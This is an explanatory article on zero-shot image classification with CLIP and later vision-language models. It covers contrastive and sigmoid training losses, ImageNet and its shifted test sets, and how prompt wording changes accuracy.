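# Zero-shot transfer of vision-language models and what ImageNet accuracy shows about robustness

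## Zero-shot transfer and the ImageNet test sets

Zero-shot transfer means using a pre-trained model on a dataset without training it on any of that dataset's labelled examples. In image recognition, the best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learns to match images with text by training on captioned images. A user can then sort new images into categories by supplying only the categories' names.

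Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly among 1,000 categories. That matched the original ResNet-50, a widely used image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, though CLIP used none of them. CLIP also lost much less accuracy than earlier models on sketches, odd camera angles and other pictures unlike ImageNet's own.

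### Contrastive training

OpenAI's researchers first trained a network to write the caption of each image. This worked poorly because people describe the same picture in many different ways and the network had to predict the exact words. Their language model, which had 63 million parameters, learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simpler system that predicted only which words occur in the caption, regardless of order. The researchers then replaced word prediction with matching whole texts to images, which made training another four times more efficient.

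Each training step uses a batch of N image-text pairs. An image encoder, which is a neural network, turns each image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for each text. A further learned step maps both kinds of list into one joint image-text space and scales each to length 1. Multiplying two of these scaled lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Comparing every image with every text fills an N by N table of these cosine similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal and mismatches in the other N² − N entries. Training raises the diagonal entries and lowers the others.

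The loss function, the quantity that training reduces, puts this precisely. Let s<sub>ij</sub> be the similarity of image i and text j, and let τ be a positive number that researchers call the temperature. Then

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text for image i, out of all N texts. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right image for text i, out of all N images. The negative logarithm of each fraction is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier, and because the two directions count equally, the whole is a symmetric cross-entropy loss.

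The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities. CLIP learns τ during training, starting at 0.07 and with a lower limit of 0.01. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with three texts, and the first is the true caption. The true caption gets a probability of about 77% at τ = 0.07 and more than 99.99% at τ = 0.01.

Each batch contained N = 32,768 image-caption pairs, so the table for one step had just over a billion entries. Radford and colleagues point out that each step therefore resembles practice on a randomly assembled recognition test with 32,768 classes and one example of each. This is why the trained model can serve as a classifier, with category names in place of captions. The loss treats every off-diagonal entry as wrong, even when a batch contains two pictures of beagles and either caption would fit both.

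### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

In computer vision, zero-shot learning used to mean recognising categories that were absent from training. For example, a model trained on pictures of horses but not zebras would have to recognise a zebra from a description. Radford and colleagues explicitly use the term more broadly, for performance on datasets the model did not train on, which they treat as a proxy for the ability to perform new tasks.

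Some datasets are good stand-ins for a real task, such as reading house numbers in Google Street View photographs. But researchers built many popular benchmarks simply to help develop general image classifiers. Radford and colleagues concede that on these benchmarks, zero-shot transfer is more a test of how well a model handles a change in the kind of picture than of whether it can perform a new task.

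The older meaning does not apply to CLIP on ImageNet. OpenAI collected the 400 million training pairs by searching public internet sources for pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries, keeping up to 20,000 pairs per query. Most of the queries came from the English Wikipedia, but the researchers also added every missing entry from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. ImageNet's classes are WordNet entries, so the queries covered all of them. ImageNet has about 1,280 labelled training photographs per class on average, and the limit for a CLIP query was more than fifteen times that. Obscure classes presumably fell far short of the limit, but a common one such as "banana" could have come close.

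CLIP may have seen every ImageNet class many times in training, along with its name, but it was not trained on ImageNet's own pairing of images and labels. Its 76.2% accuracy shows that it can match images to ordinary names well enough to agree with ImageNet's annotators most of the time, but not that it can recognize unfamiliar kinds of things.

This was still a large advance over Visual N-Grams, a 2017 system that was the first tested this way and reached 11.5% on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues warn against treating the difference as a comparison of methods, since CLIP had ten times the training data and used nearly a hundred times the computation per prediction.

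### ImageNet

According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), ImageNet began as an effort to find pictures for most English nouns, and by August 2014 it held about 14.2 million images under 21,841 WordNet entries. Most published ImageNet scores use a much smaller subset of 1,000 classes, which the organisers of an annual competition selected. No class in the subset is a broader category containing another, so "dog" cannot appear beside "Norfolk terrier". Crowd workers checked the photographs, which came from Flickr and other search engines, and each photograph has exactly one label.

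The 2012 version of the competition data became the standard. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) lists 1.3 million training images (more exactly, 1.28 million), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers held back. Most researchers have since used the validation set as their test set. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's best guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy requires only that the label be among the five best guesses. CLIP's top-5 accuracy was 95%.

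### How researchers made the shifted test sets

A model might score well on the validation set by relying on patterns that hold only in photographs like ImageNet's. To check, researchers have built shifted test sets, which keep some or all of ImageNet's classes but use images collected or drawn differently. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven of these sets.

| Test set | Images | Classes | Origin of the images |
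|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set, for comparison | 50,000 | 1,000 | Photographs from Flickr and other search engines |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Flickr photographs from about the same years |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches from Google Images |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Artworks, toys and other renditions, mostly from Flickr |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo |
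| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet | Photographs that crowd workers took at home |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 1,109 main frames plus neighbouring frames | 30 broader classes | ImageNet's video collection |
| YTBB-Robust | 2,030 main frames plus neighbouring frames | 24 broader classes | YouTube videos |

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2 to find out whether years of tuning against the same validation images had inflated models' scores. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, with similar upload dates and the original instructions to crowd workers, but accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Over-tuning is an unlikely cause, because the ranking of models barely changed and newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. The researchers attribute the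 drop to slightly harder images, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. The size of the drop is disputed. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites a re-analysis that corrects for statistical bias in the selection of the new images and puts the drop at 3.6 points.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, taking 100 results per class and deleting the unsuitable ones by hand. When fewer than 50 remained in a class, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, classified only 12% of the sketches correctly. Recht and colleagues measured its accuracy on the ordinary validation photographs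 at 56.5%.

ImageNet's original annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." To build ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Basart and their co-workers instead looked for renditions by searching for class names together with words such as "cartoon", "origami" and "tattoo". Crowd workers and then graduate students filtered the results. The team chose 200 classes that have plenty of renditions and that people can easily tell apart. A ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from these classes and 63.9% of the renditions. ImageNet-R also includes most of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings for its classes, so good results on both sets are not independent evidence.

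ImageNet-A contains only pictures that ResNet-50 classifiers failed on. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs and threw out every one that either of two ResNet-50 networks got right in any of ten crops, or for which either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear and picked clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the network filter and 80 made it into the final set. Many failures came from spurious features, which accompany a class in the training data without being part of it. For example, the networks linked snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds.

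This makes ImageNet-A scores hard to interpret. ResNet-50 does badly by design, and other models do badly to the extent that they share its mistakes. A model gains an advantage just by making different errors from ResNet-50, which it would not on an unfiltered set of difficult photographs. The researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of the images correctly.

*ObjectNet* is the only one of these sets made of photographs taken on request. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers photograph household objects in their own kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. An app randomly chose which way each worker should turn the object and which of three viewpoints to photograph it from, so a chair might lie on its back on a bed. The app described most objects only in words, to avoid steering workers toward typical examples. Networks trained on ImageNet showed a performance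 drop of 40–45%, even though the objects are mostly centred and in full view. The dataset deliberately has no training set, and every image has a red border one pixel wide so that others can trace copies in future training data.

The two video sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, test whether a model changes its answer when the picture hardly changes. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one main frame from each video and up to ten frames on either side, about a third of a second each way. Four reviewers removed neighbouring frames that looked noticeably different from the main frame. The pm-0 score uses the main frame alone, while pm-10 counts a video as correct only if the model gets every remaining frame right. The median drop from pm-0 to pm-10 was 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. Radford and colleagues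 average the two scores.

The classes in the video sets are also broader than ImageNet's, and some of the matches between them are awkward. ImageNet has no general class for people, so for "person" the evaluators pool a model's scores for "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver".

### Natural and synthetic shifts

All seven sets count as natural distribution shifts in the terms of Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. A natural shift relies on unmodified images. A synthetic shift involves altering existing images in order to test robustness. (Their study also covers seven natural shifts, but a different seven: it counts each video set twice and leaves out the sketches and renditions. Averages "over seven natural shifts" from the two papers are not comparable.)

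The usual example of a synthetic shift is ImageNet-C. *RobustART* (2021) describes it as applying 15 types of corruption, from noise and blur to simulated weather, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce, the label stays the same, and the experimenter knows exactly what changed and by how much. With a natural shift, lighting, background, camera and choice of object may all change together.

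Researchers disagree about whether success on synthetic tests carries over to natural ones. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found little or no transfer from current synthetic tests to natural ones. Hendrycks, Basart and their co-workers partly disagree. When they trained a ResNet-50 on artificially distorted images, its error on ImageNet-R fell from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%. But the distortions they tried helped little when they tested a classifier of North American shopfronts on French ones, where error rates roughly doubled. Most likely, distorting textures in training prepares a model for other changes of texture and little else. A score on ImageNet-C therefore cannot replace tests on the natural sets, and a gain on one natural set may not extend to another.

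CLIP's results stood out because it improved accuracy on natural shifts, where years of work had achieved little. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports, for instance, that most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. Researchers call such an advantage effective robustness when it exceeds what a model's ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicts.

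These test sets count as "shifted" by comparison with ImageNet's photographs. A drawing of a goldfish is unfamiliar to a network trained only on photographs, but CLIP trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the open internet, where drawings, toys and tattoos are common. It is unclear whether a high score on these sets shows that a model recognises objects in whatever form they appear, or only that its training data already included pictures of the same kind.

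## How an image-text model is turned into a classifier

After training, CLIP can score the similarity between any image and any text, but it has no list of categories. Radford and colleagues supply that list as text, and their procedure has barely changed since 2021.

### From class names to an answer

The steps are as follows:

1. Write a text for each class in the candidate label set, which is the list of class names among which the model must choose. The text usually follows a prompt template, a sentence with a slot for the name, such as "a photo of a {label}."
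2. Run each text through the text encoder and scale the resulting vector to length 1.
3. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix. For ImageNet, a model whose joint space has 512 dimensions needs a matrix of 1,000 rows and 512 columns.
4. Run the image through the image encoder and scale its vector to length 1 as well.
5. Multiply the matrix by the image vector. The result is one cosine similarity per class.
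6. Divide each similarity by the temperature τ and apply the softmax function, which converts the numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.
7. Take the class with the largest probability as the answer.

If v is the image vector, w<sub>c</sub> the text vector of class c, and C the number of classes, the probability of class c is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\,v\cdot w_c/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{\,v\cdot w_k/\tau}}$$

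This is the first fraction of CLIP's training loss, with the class texts replacing the captions in a batch. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) still gives the zero-shot classifier in the same form.

Suppose the candidate labels are "beagle", "basset" and "tabby cat", and a photograph of a beagle has cosine similarities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.21 with the three texts. Dividing the similarities by 0.01, CLIP's lowest temperature, gives 27, 25 and 21. The softmax then gives probabilities of about 0.88 for the beagle, 0.12 for the basset and 0.002 for the cat.

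Raw cosines this low are normal even for a good match. In *M2-Encoder*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2024) treated pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.25 as well matched when they cleaned the training data for an image-text model at the Chinese company Ant Group. The differences between classes are even smaller. If the basset's cosine rose from 0.25 to 0.28, the basset would become the top class, with a probability of 0.73. A small shift in a class's text vector, such as one caused by changing the prompt, can therefore change the answer for some images.

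The temperature τ changes the probabilities but not the predicted class, because dividing every similarity by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. With τ = 0.07, the original three cosines give 0.46, 0.35 and 0.20, and the beagle still comes first. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy therefore do not depend on τ, and an evaluator can skip the softmax. *TIPSv2* (2026) takes the class whose text vector is nearest to the image's. The temperature matters only if someone uses the probabilities themselves, for example to set aside doubtful cases. Those probabilities compare only the classes in the list, so a photograph of a teapot would still receive three probabilities that add up to 1.

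### Averaging several prompts

For ImageNet, Radford and colleagues write 80 texts per class from templates such as "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small ...". They encode all 80 texts and average the vectors to form a prompt ensemble. The standard recipe then scales the average back to length 1, as *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021) describes for ALIGN, a Google model similar to CLIP. Ensembling added 2.9 points to ALIGN's ImageNet accuracy. *CoRe* (2026), which presents a new training method, still uses the 80-prompt ensemble on all 50,000 validation images.

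The evaluator averages the text embeddings for each class before scoring any images. Encoding 80 texts for each of 1,000 classes takes 80,000 passes through the text encoder, but this happens only once, and the evaluator then stores 1,000 vectors, the same number as with a single template. Scoring the whole validation set takes 50 million similarity calculations, whereas running 80 separate classifiers and averaging their probabilities would take 4 billion.

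The dot product distributes over addition, so an image's similarity to the plain average of several text vectors equals the average of its similarities to each vector. Rescaling the averaged vector to length 1 can change the result. Unit vectors that point in different directions have an average shorter than 1, and the more they spread, the shorter it gets. Suppose two classes both have an average cosine of 0.25 with an image, but their averaged vectors have lengths 0.95 and 0.90. After rescaling, the cosines are 0.263 and 0.278, so the class with the more spread-out prompt vectors becomes about four times as probable as the other at τ = 0.01. A prompt ensemble is therefore close to, but not exactly, an average of the templates' similarities.

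### Models trained with a sigmoid loss

Many newer models do not use CLIP's loss. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced SigLIP, which replaces the competition among all texts in a batch with a separate yes-or-no question for each pair: do this image and this text belong together? The model's probability of "yes" for image i and text j is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,s_{ij}+b)}}$$

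where s<sub>ij</sub> is the cosine similarity as before, and training sets the numbers a and b. This is the logistic, or sigmoid, function. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, kept this loss and added others, including one for writing captions. The caption-writing component serves only during training and is not part of the released model, so classification again needs just an image encoder and a text encoder.

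Evaluators score these models on ImageNet much as they score CLIP. They build one vector per class, compute each vector's cosine with the image vector, and choose the class with the highest cosine. The sigmoid rises with the cosine when a is positive, so this class also has the highest probability of "yes".

The probabilities mean something different, because they need not add up to 1. With a = 100 and b = −28, for instance, the three cosines in the beagle example give about 0.27, 0.05 and 0.001. The beagle still ranks first, but all three probabilities are low, which suggests that probably none of the texts fits. This could be useful when the right answer may be missing from the list. Top-1 accuracy depends only on which text ranks first, so the ImageNet scores of CLIP and SigLIP models are comparable despite their different losses.

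### The text encoder as a source of classifier weights

A linear classifier multiplies an image's features by one set of weights per class and picks the class with the highest total. The weights usually come from training on labelled images, but here the text encoder generates them, which is why Radford and colleagues describe it as a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another. Adding a class means encoding one more sentence. They trace zero-shot image classifiers of this form to 2015. The result differs from an ordinary linear classifier in that every weight vector has length 1 and there is no bias term, the constant that would let a classifier favour common classes.

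A zero-shot classifier can be compared with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained with labels on top of a model's frozen image features. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP matched a probe trained on the same features with 16 labelled images per class, or 16,000 in total. They attribute this to text specifying the concept directly, whereas a single example photograph contains many things and doesn't show which one the label refers to.

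They also tried to combine the two sources of information by training a probe on a few examples, with a penalty for moving its weights away from the text-generated ones. When they tuned the penalty, the best strength was often so high that the result was just the zero-shot classifier.

Sixteen images per class is a weak baseline, however, because ImageNet has about 1,280. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* reports 85.4% for a probe trained on all of them with CLIP's features, which is 9 points above CLIP's zero-shot score. Both classifiers are linear and use the same kind of features, so the difference roughly measures how much accuracy better class vectors could still add.

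The gap between zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy has since narrowed to about 4 points. The largest SigLIP 2 model scores 85.0% zero-shot, and *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports 85.4% for its largest model. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), also from Meta, lists linear-probe scores of 89.1% and 89.3% for the two.

Learning the class vectors from labelled images could close part of the remaining gap. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) chose not to do this in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* because the result would no longer be zero-shot.

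### When a larger text encoder lowers accuracy

The text encoder generates the classifier, but a bigger text encoder does not always generate a better one, as Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero showed in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (September 2026). They combined five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) with six text encoders (3 to 145 million) and trained all 30 combinations on two public collections of captioned web images, CC3M (3 million pairs) and CC12M (12 million). They then averaged zero-shot performance over 30 tasks, including ImageNet and several of its shifted versions.

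For most image encoders, performance rose with the size of the text encoder up to a point and then fell. On CC12M, the best text encoder had fewer than 40 million parameters for every image encoder except the largest, which did best with the largest text encoder. The standard mid-sized CLIP design, with 86 million parameters for images and 63 million for text, averaged 37.7%. Cutting the text encoder to 18 million parameters raised the average to 38.1% and reduced the total parameter count by 31%.

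Total size was a poor guide to performance. Char and colleagues fitted this formula to the CC12M results, with N<sub>v</sub> and N<sub>t</sub> as the image and text encoders' parameter counts in millions and the other symbols as fitted constants:

$$\hat{y} = (\beta_0+\beta_1\log_{10}N_v)\,\left(1-e^{-kN_t}\right)\,e^{-c\left(\log_{10}(N_v/N_t)-r_0\right)^2}$$

The first factor is a ceiling that the image encoder sets, and the second is a benefit from the text encoder that levels off. The third is a penalty when the ratio between the two encoders' sizes is above or below its best value. The formula explained about 95% of the variation among models left out of the fit, compared with 24% for a formula based on total parameters alone.

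The accuracy of linear probes on the same image encoders instead rose or levelled off as the text encoder grew, so the image features had not deteriorated. The decline came from overfitting. Models with oversized text encoders fitted their training pairs better but transferred worse, and their vectors for matching images and texts ended up further apart. Stronger weight decay, a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small, removed the drop when the researchers applied it to the text encoder alone. Applying it only to the image encoder made performance worse.

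These were small training sets, and CLIP's was more than thirty times the size of CC12M. A text encoder has less opportunity to overfit with far more data, and results from larger models suggest that enlarging it helps slightly rather than hurts. *Xray-Visual Models* reports that zero-shot ImageNet accuracy rose from 71.2% to 72.1% as the text encoder grew from 12 layers to 36, while linear-probe accuracy stayed at about 83%. Bolya and colleagues saw no benefit from enlarging their text encoder, and Radford and colleagues had already found that CLIP was less sensitive to the text encoder's capacity than to the image encoder's.

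A more capable language model does not always make a better text encoder for classification. Xray-Visual's ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.2% to 77.1% when a frozen 1-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, replaced its text encoder.

### Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 2017 to 2026

Most of the progress in zero-shot ImageNet accuracy came in 2021. Visual N-Grams had reached 11.5% in 2017, CLIP reached 76.2% in early 2021, and Google's BASIC reached 85.7% later that year. Google's CoCa reached 86.3% in 2022. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) then raised BASIC's accuracy to 88.3% by retraining it with Lion, a new optimiser (the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training).

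The highest published zero-shot ImageNet accuracy appears to be 88.5%, which Guo and colleagues reported in January 2024 for a model with 10 billion parameters. That is 0.2 points above the previous best, the Lion result, a difference of 100 of the 50,000 validation images. Guo and colleagues give the margin as 2.2 points, but their comparison stops at CoCa and omits Lion. Later models have scored lower, including the text-aligned version of Meta's image model in *DINOv3* (2025).

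| Model | Year | Zero-shot accuracy | Main training data | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual N-Grams | 2017 | 11.5% | Photographs with user-written text | Radford and colleagues |
| CLIP | 2021 | 76.2% | 400 million image-text pairs | Radford and colleagues |
| ALIGN | 2021 | 76.4% | Web images with unfiltered or lightly filtered text | Guo and colleagues |
| BASIC | 2021 | 85.7% | Labelled images, then 6.6 billion pairs | Guo and colleagues |
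| CoCa | 2022 | 86.3% | Labelled images and image-text pairs | Guo and colleagues |
| BASIC with Lion | 2023 | 88.3% | As for BASIC | *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* |
| M2-Encoder-10B | 2024 | 88.5% | 6 billion pairs, half Chinese and half English | Guo and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 2025 | 85.0% | 10 billion web images with text in 109 languages | Tschannen and colleagues |
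| Perception Encoder, largest | 2025 | 85.4% | 5.4 billion pairs and 22 million videos | Bolya and colleagues |
| DINOv3 with text encoder | 2025 | 82.3% | Images alone, with text added afterwards | *DINOv3* |
| Xray-Visual | 2026 | 83.3% | Social-media images and videos with captions and hashtags | *Xray-Visual Models* |

The figures are not directly comparable. BASIC's image encoder learned to classify images from JFT, Google's internal collection of photographs with category labels, before it was trained on captions. Bolya and colleagues call JFT "likely tuned for ImageNet". *CoCa* (2022) acknowledges that a model it calls zero-shot may have been pre-trained on relevant labelled data, as long as the transfer itself uses none.

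ImageNet's labels can also influence a model indirectly, through the selection of its training images. Tschannen and colleagues note that DFN, a family of models that reaches 84.3% accuracy, learned from web images chosen by a filter that its developers had trained partly on ImageNet. Some of these models therefore had much more help with ImageNet's categories than CLIP did.

The models also differ in size and image resolution. DINOv3's image encoder has about 300 million parameters, compared with 1.9 billion for the largest Perception Encoder. At that smaller size, SigLIP 2 reaches 83.1% and Perception Encoder 83.5%, so DINOv3 trails them by only about a point. The quantity of training data matters far more. *CoRe*, trained on CC12M, reaches 50.9% with the same 80 prompts.

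Recent developers have also had reasons not to optimise for ImageNet. The LLaMA text encoder lowered Xray-Visual's ImageNet accuracy by 2 points but improved its results on all three of Meta's internal tests of matching adverts with other adverts and with short videos.

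## How prompt wording changes the score

The text encoder turns each class's prompt into that class's weights, so changing the prompt changes the classifier. When Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on ImageNet, the template "A photo of a {label}." added 1.3 percentage points to accuracy over the bare class name, and averaging 80 templates added another 3.5. Across 36 datasets, combining better templates with averaging added almost 5 points on average, about as much as using four times the computing power with bare class names.

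"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, gives two explanations for why prompt wording changes the score. Few of the texts in CLIP's training data were single words, so "beagle" alone is an unusual input, while "a photo of a beagle" looks like a caption. A class name alone can also have several meanings. One dataset of pet photographs includes boxers, which a text encoder could mistake for athletes, and "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet" makes the meaning clear.

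The second explanation cannot account for the 1.3-point gain on ImageNet, where every class shares one template. ImageNet has separate classes for the machine and the bird called a crane, and "a photo of a crane" is as ambiguous as "crane". The gain probably comes from the template making the prompt more like a caption.

The benefit of averaging also varies between studies. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared one template with an average of OpenAI's selected templates on four smaller CLIP models. Averaging added 1.3 to 2.2 points on ImageNet, well below the 3.5 points reported elsewhere.

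### One word can move accuracy by several points

Zhou and colleagues also tried several wordings on four other datasets, using a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Dataset | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | a photo of {label}. | 80.81% |
| | a {label}. | 82.68% |
| | a photo of a {label}. | 86.29% |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | a photo of a {label}. | 60.86% |
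| | a flower photo of a {label}. | 65.81% |
| | a photo of a {label}, a type of flower. | 66.14% |
| DTD (textures) | a photo of a {label}. | 39.83% |
| | a photo of a {label} texture. | 40.25% |
| | {label} texture. | 42.32% |
| EuroSAT (land use from satellites) | a photo of a {label}. | 24.17% |
| | a satellite photo of {label}. | 37.46% |
| | a centered satellite photo of {label}. | 37.56% |

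The word "satellite" accounts for nearly all of the 13-point gain on EuroSAT, and anyone who knew where the pictures came from could have thought of it. The Caltech101 results are harder to predict. Changing "a photo of {label}." to "a photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 5.5 points, or about 135 more correct answers on the 2,465 test images, and the shorter "a {label}." also beat "a photo of {label}." A user without labelled images would have had no way to know which of these three prompts was best.

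### Sensitivity in newer models

Newer models depend less on the template. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) tested the largest SigLIP 2 model and a large model from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP. They used seven templates that OpenAI had picked from its 80 and kept the class names the same throughout. One template begins with "itap", which stands for "I took a picture" according to the *zero shot metadata* page of OpenCLIP's documentation.

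| Text for each class | SigLIP 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| {label} | 83.38% | 83.04% |
| itap of a {label} | 84.53% | 83.95% |
| a bad photo of the {label} | 83.97% | 83.27% |
| a photo of the large {label} | 82.32% | 83.16% |
| a photo of the small {label} | 81.75% | 83.15% |
| art of the {label} | 81.35% | 81.16% |
| a {label} in a video game | 80.01% | 82.72% |
| a origami {label} | 79.94% | 80.36% |
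| Average of the seven templates | 85.03% | 84.54% |

With SigLIP 2, five of the seven templates scored lower than the bare class name, but the average of all seven scored higher than any single template. The average gained about 1.6 points over the bare name, compared with nearly 5 for CLIP in 2021, though the two studies may not have used the same class names. In a wider comparison, Volkov and colleagues also found smaller gains for newer models. Replacing ImageNet's original class names, used alone, with OpenAI's reworded names and the seven-template average added 7.2 points for CLIP and between 2.8 and 4.3 for the newer models.

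With these improved texts, OpenAI's best CLIP model scored 77.0%, compared with the 76.2% OpenAI published. Wording alone can therefore change a score by more than the 0.2 points that separate the two highest published zero-shot scores.

A benchmark from November 2025 suggests that SigLIP models are much more sensitive to wording than CLIP models. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, took 40,000 photographs from the COCO dataset, each with five captions written by people, and generated up to six paraphrases of each caption. Some paraphrases add a phrase such as "In this image", and others replace a word with a synonym or reorder the sentence. The benchmark, LGIP, measures how far the image-text similarity moves when the meaning stays the same:

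$$E_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(I,c)-s(I,c')\,\big|$$

Here s is the cosine similarity, I is an image, c is its caption, c′ is a paraphrase of that caption, and 𝔼 is the average over all such cases. Lee also changed one fact in some captions, such as replacing "cat" with "person", and counted how often the original caption scored higher than the false one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

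| Model | Average change under paraphrase | Original beats false caption |
|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP | 0.005 | 90% |
| OpenAI CLIP, two sizes | 0.008–0.009 | 87% |
| OpenCLIP, two large models | 0.008–0.010 | 90–91% |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 54% |
| SigLIP 2 base | 0.041 | 65% |
| SigLIP base, two resolutions | 0.055–0.058 | 46–47% |

A change of 0.055 is large when the gap between two similar classes can be 0.02. But SigLIP's answers don't necessarily change five times as often, because classification depends only on the ranking of the classes. If "In this image" lowered the similarity of every class by 0.05, every prediction would stay the same. Cosine similarities also span different ranges in different models, so the same change can matter more in one model than in another.

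The last column raises another doubt, because the SigLIP base models did no better than chance even when Lee replaced the object itself. A model that could not tell "cat" from "person" could hardly sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, yet Volkov and colleagues measured 83% accuracy there for a larger SigLIP model. Lee attributes the weakness to the sigmoid loss, which scores each image-caption pair independently. Incorrect text preprocessing could produce the same pattern, because SigLIP's text encoder expects every text to be padded to a fixed length and the model scores worse without the padding. Lee used each model's official preprocessing, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

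The accuracy figures from Volkov and colleagues show a much smaller difference in prompt sensitivity between the two models. SigLIP 2's ImageNet accuracy varied by 4.6 points between its best and worst single prompts, and OpenCLIP's varied by 3.6.

Some recent models also accept an instruction, which adds another choice of wording. *Clipstral* (2026), which introduces a model for images, video and multilingual text, compares rival models using their default instruction and one tuned to the task. For the ImageNet family, the tuned instruction for Qwen3-VL-Embedding is "Represent the given image for classification". Across four average scores covering classification and retrieval, tuned instructions changed the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model's results by between +0.7 and +4.3 points. For EmbeddingGemma 2, the change ranged from −0.8 to +2.0 points, so tuning does not always help.

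### Descriptions from language models, and random words

Researchers can ask a language model to describe each class instead of writing templates by hand. Menon and Vondrick proposed this in 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3 to list features of each class. The classifier scores an image against a text for each feature, such as "waffle, which has a round shape", and averages the similarities for each class, much as a prompt ensemble does.

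In *What Does a Platypus Look Like?*, Pratt and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to write whole sentences as prompts. When asked "What does a viaduct look like?", GPT-3 described one as "a bridge composed of several spans supported by piers or pillars". These prompts beat hand-written templates by more than one percentage point on ImageNet.

*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Menon and Vondrick's descriptions help by telling the classifier what to look for. Its method, WaffleCLIP, replaces the descriptions with random words or characters, as in "A photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m", and uses 30 such additions per class. The table gives results for a mid-sized CLIP model, averaged over eight datasets and for ImageNet alone.

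| Text for each class | Eight datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a {label}." alone | 57.34% | 62.01% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56% | 63.12% |
| One random set of GPT-3's descriptions, the same for every class | 58.16% | 62.89% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% | 63.31% |
| Each class given another class's descriptions | 55.03% | 59.62% |

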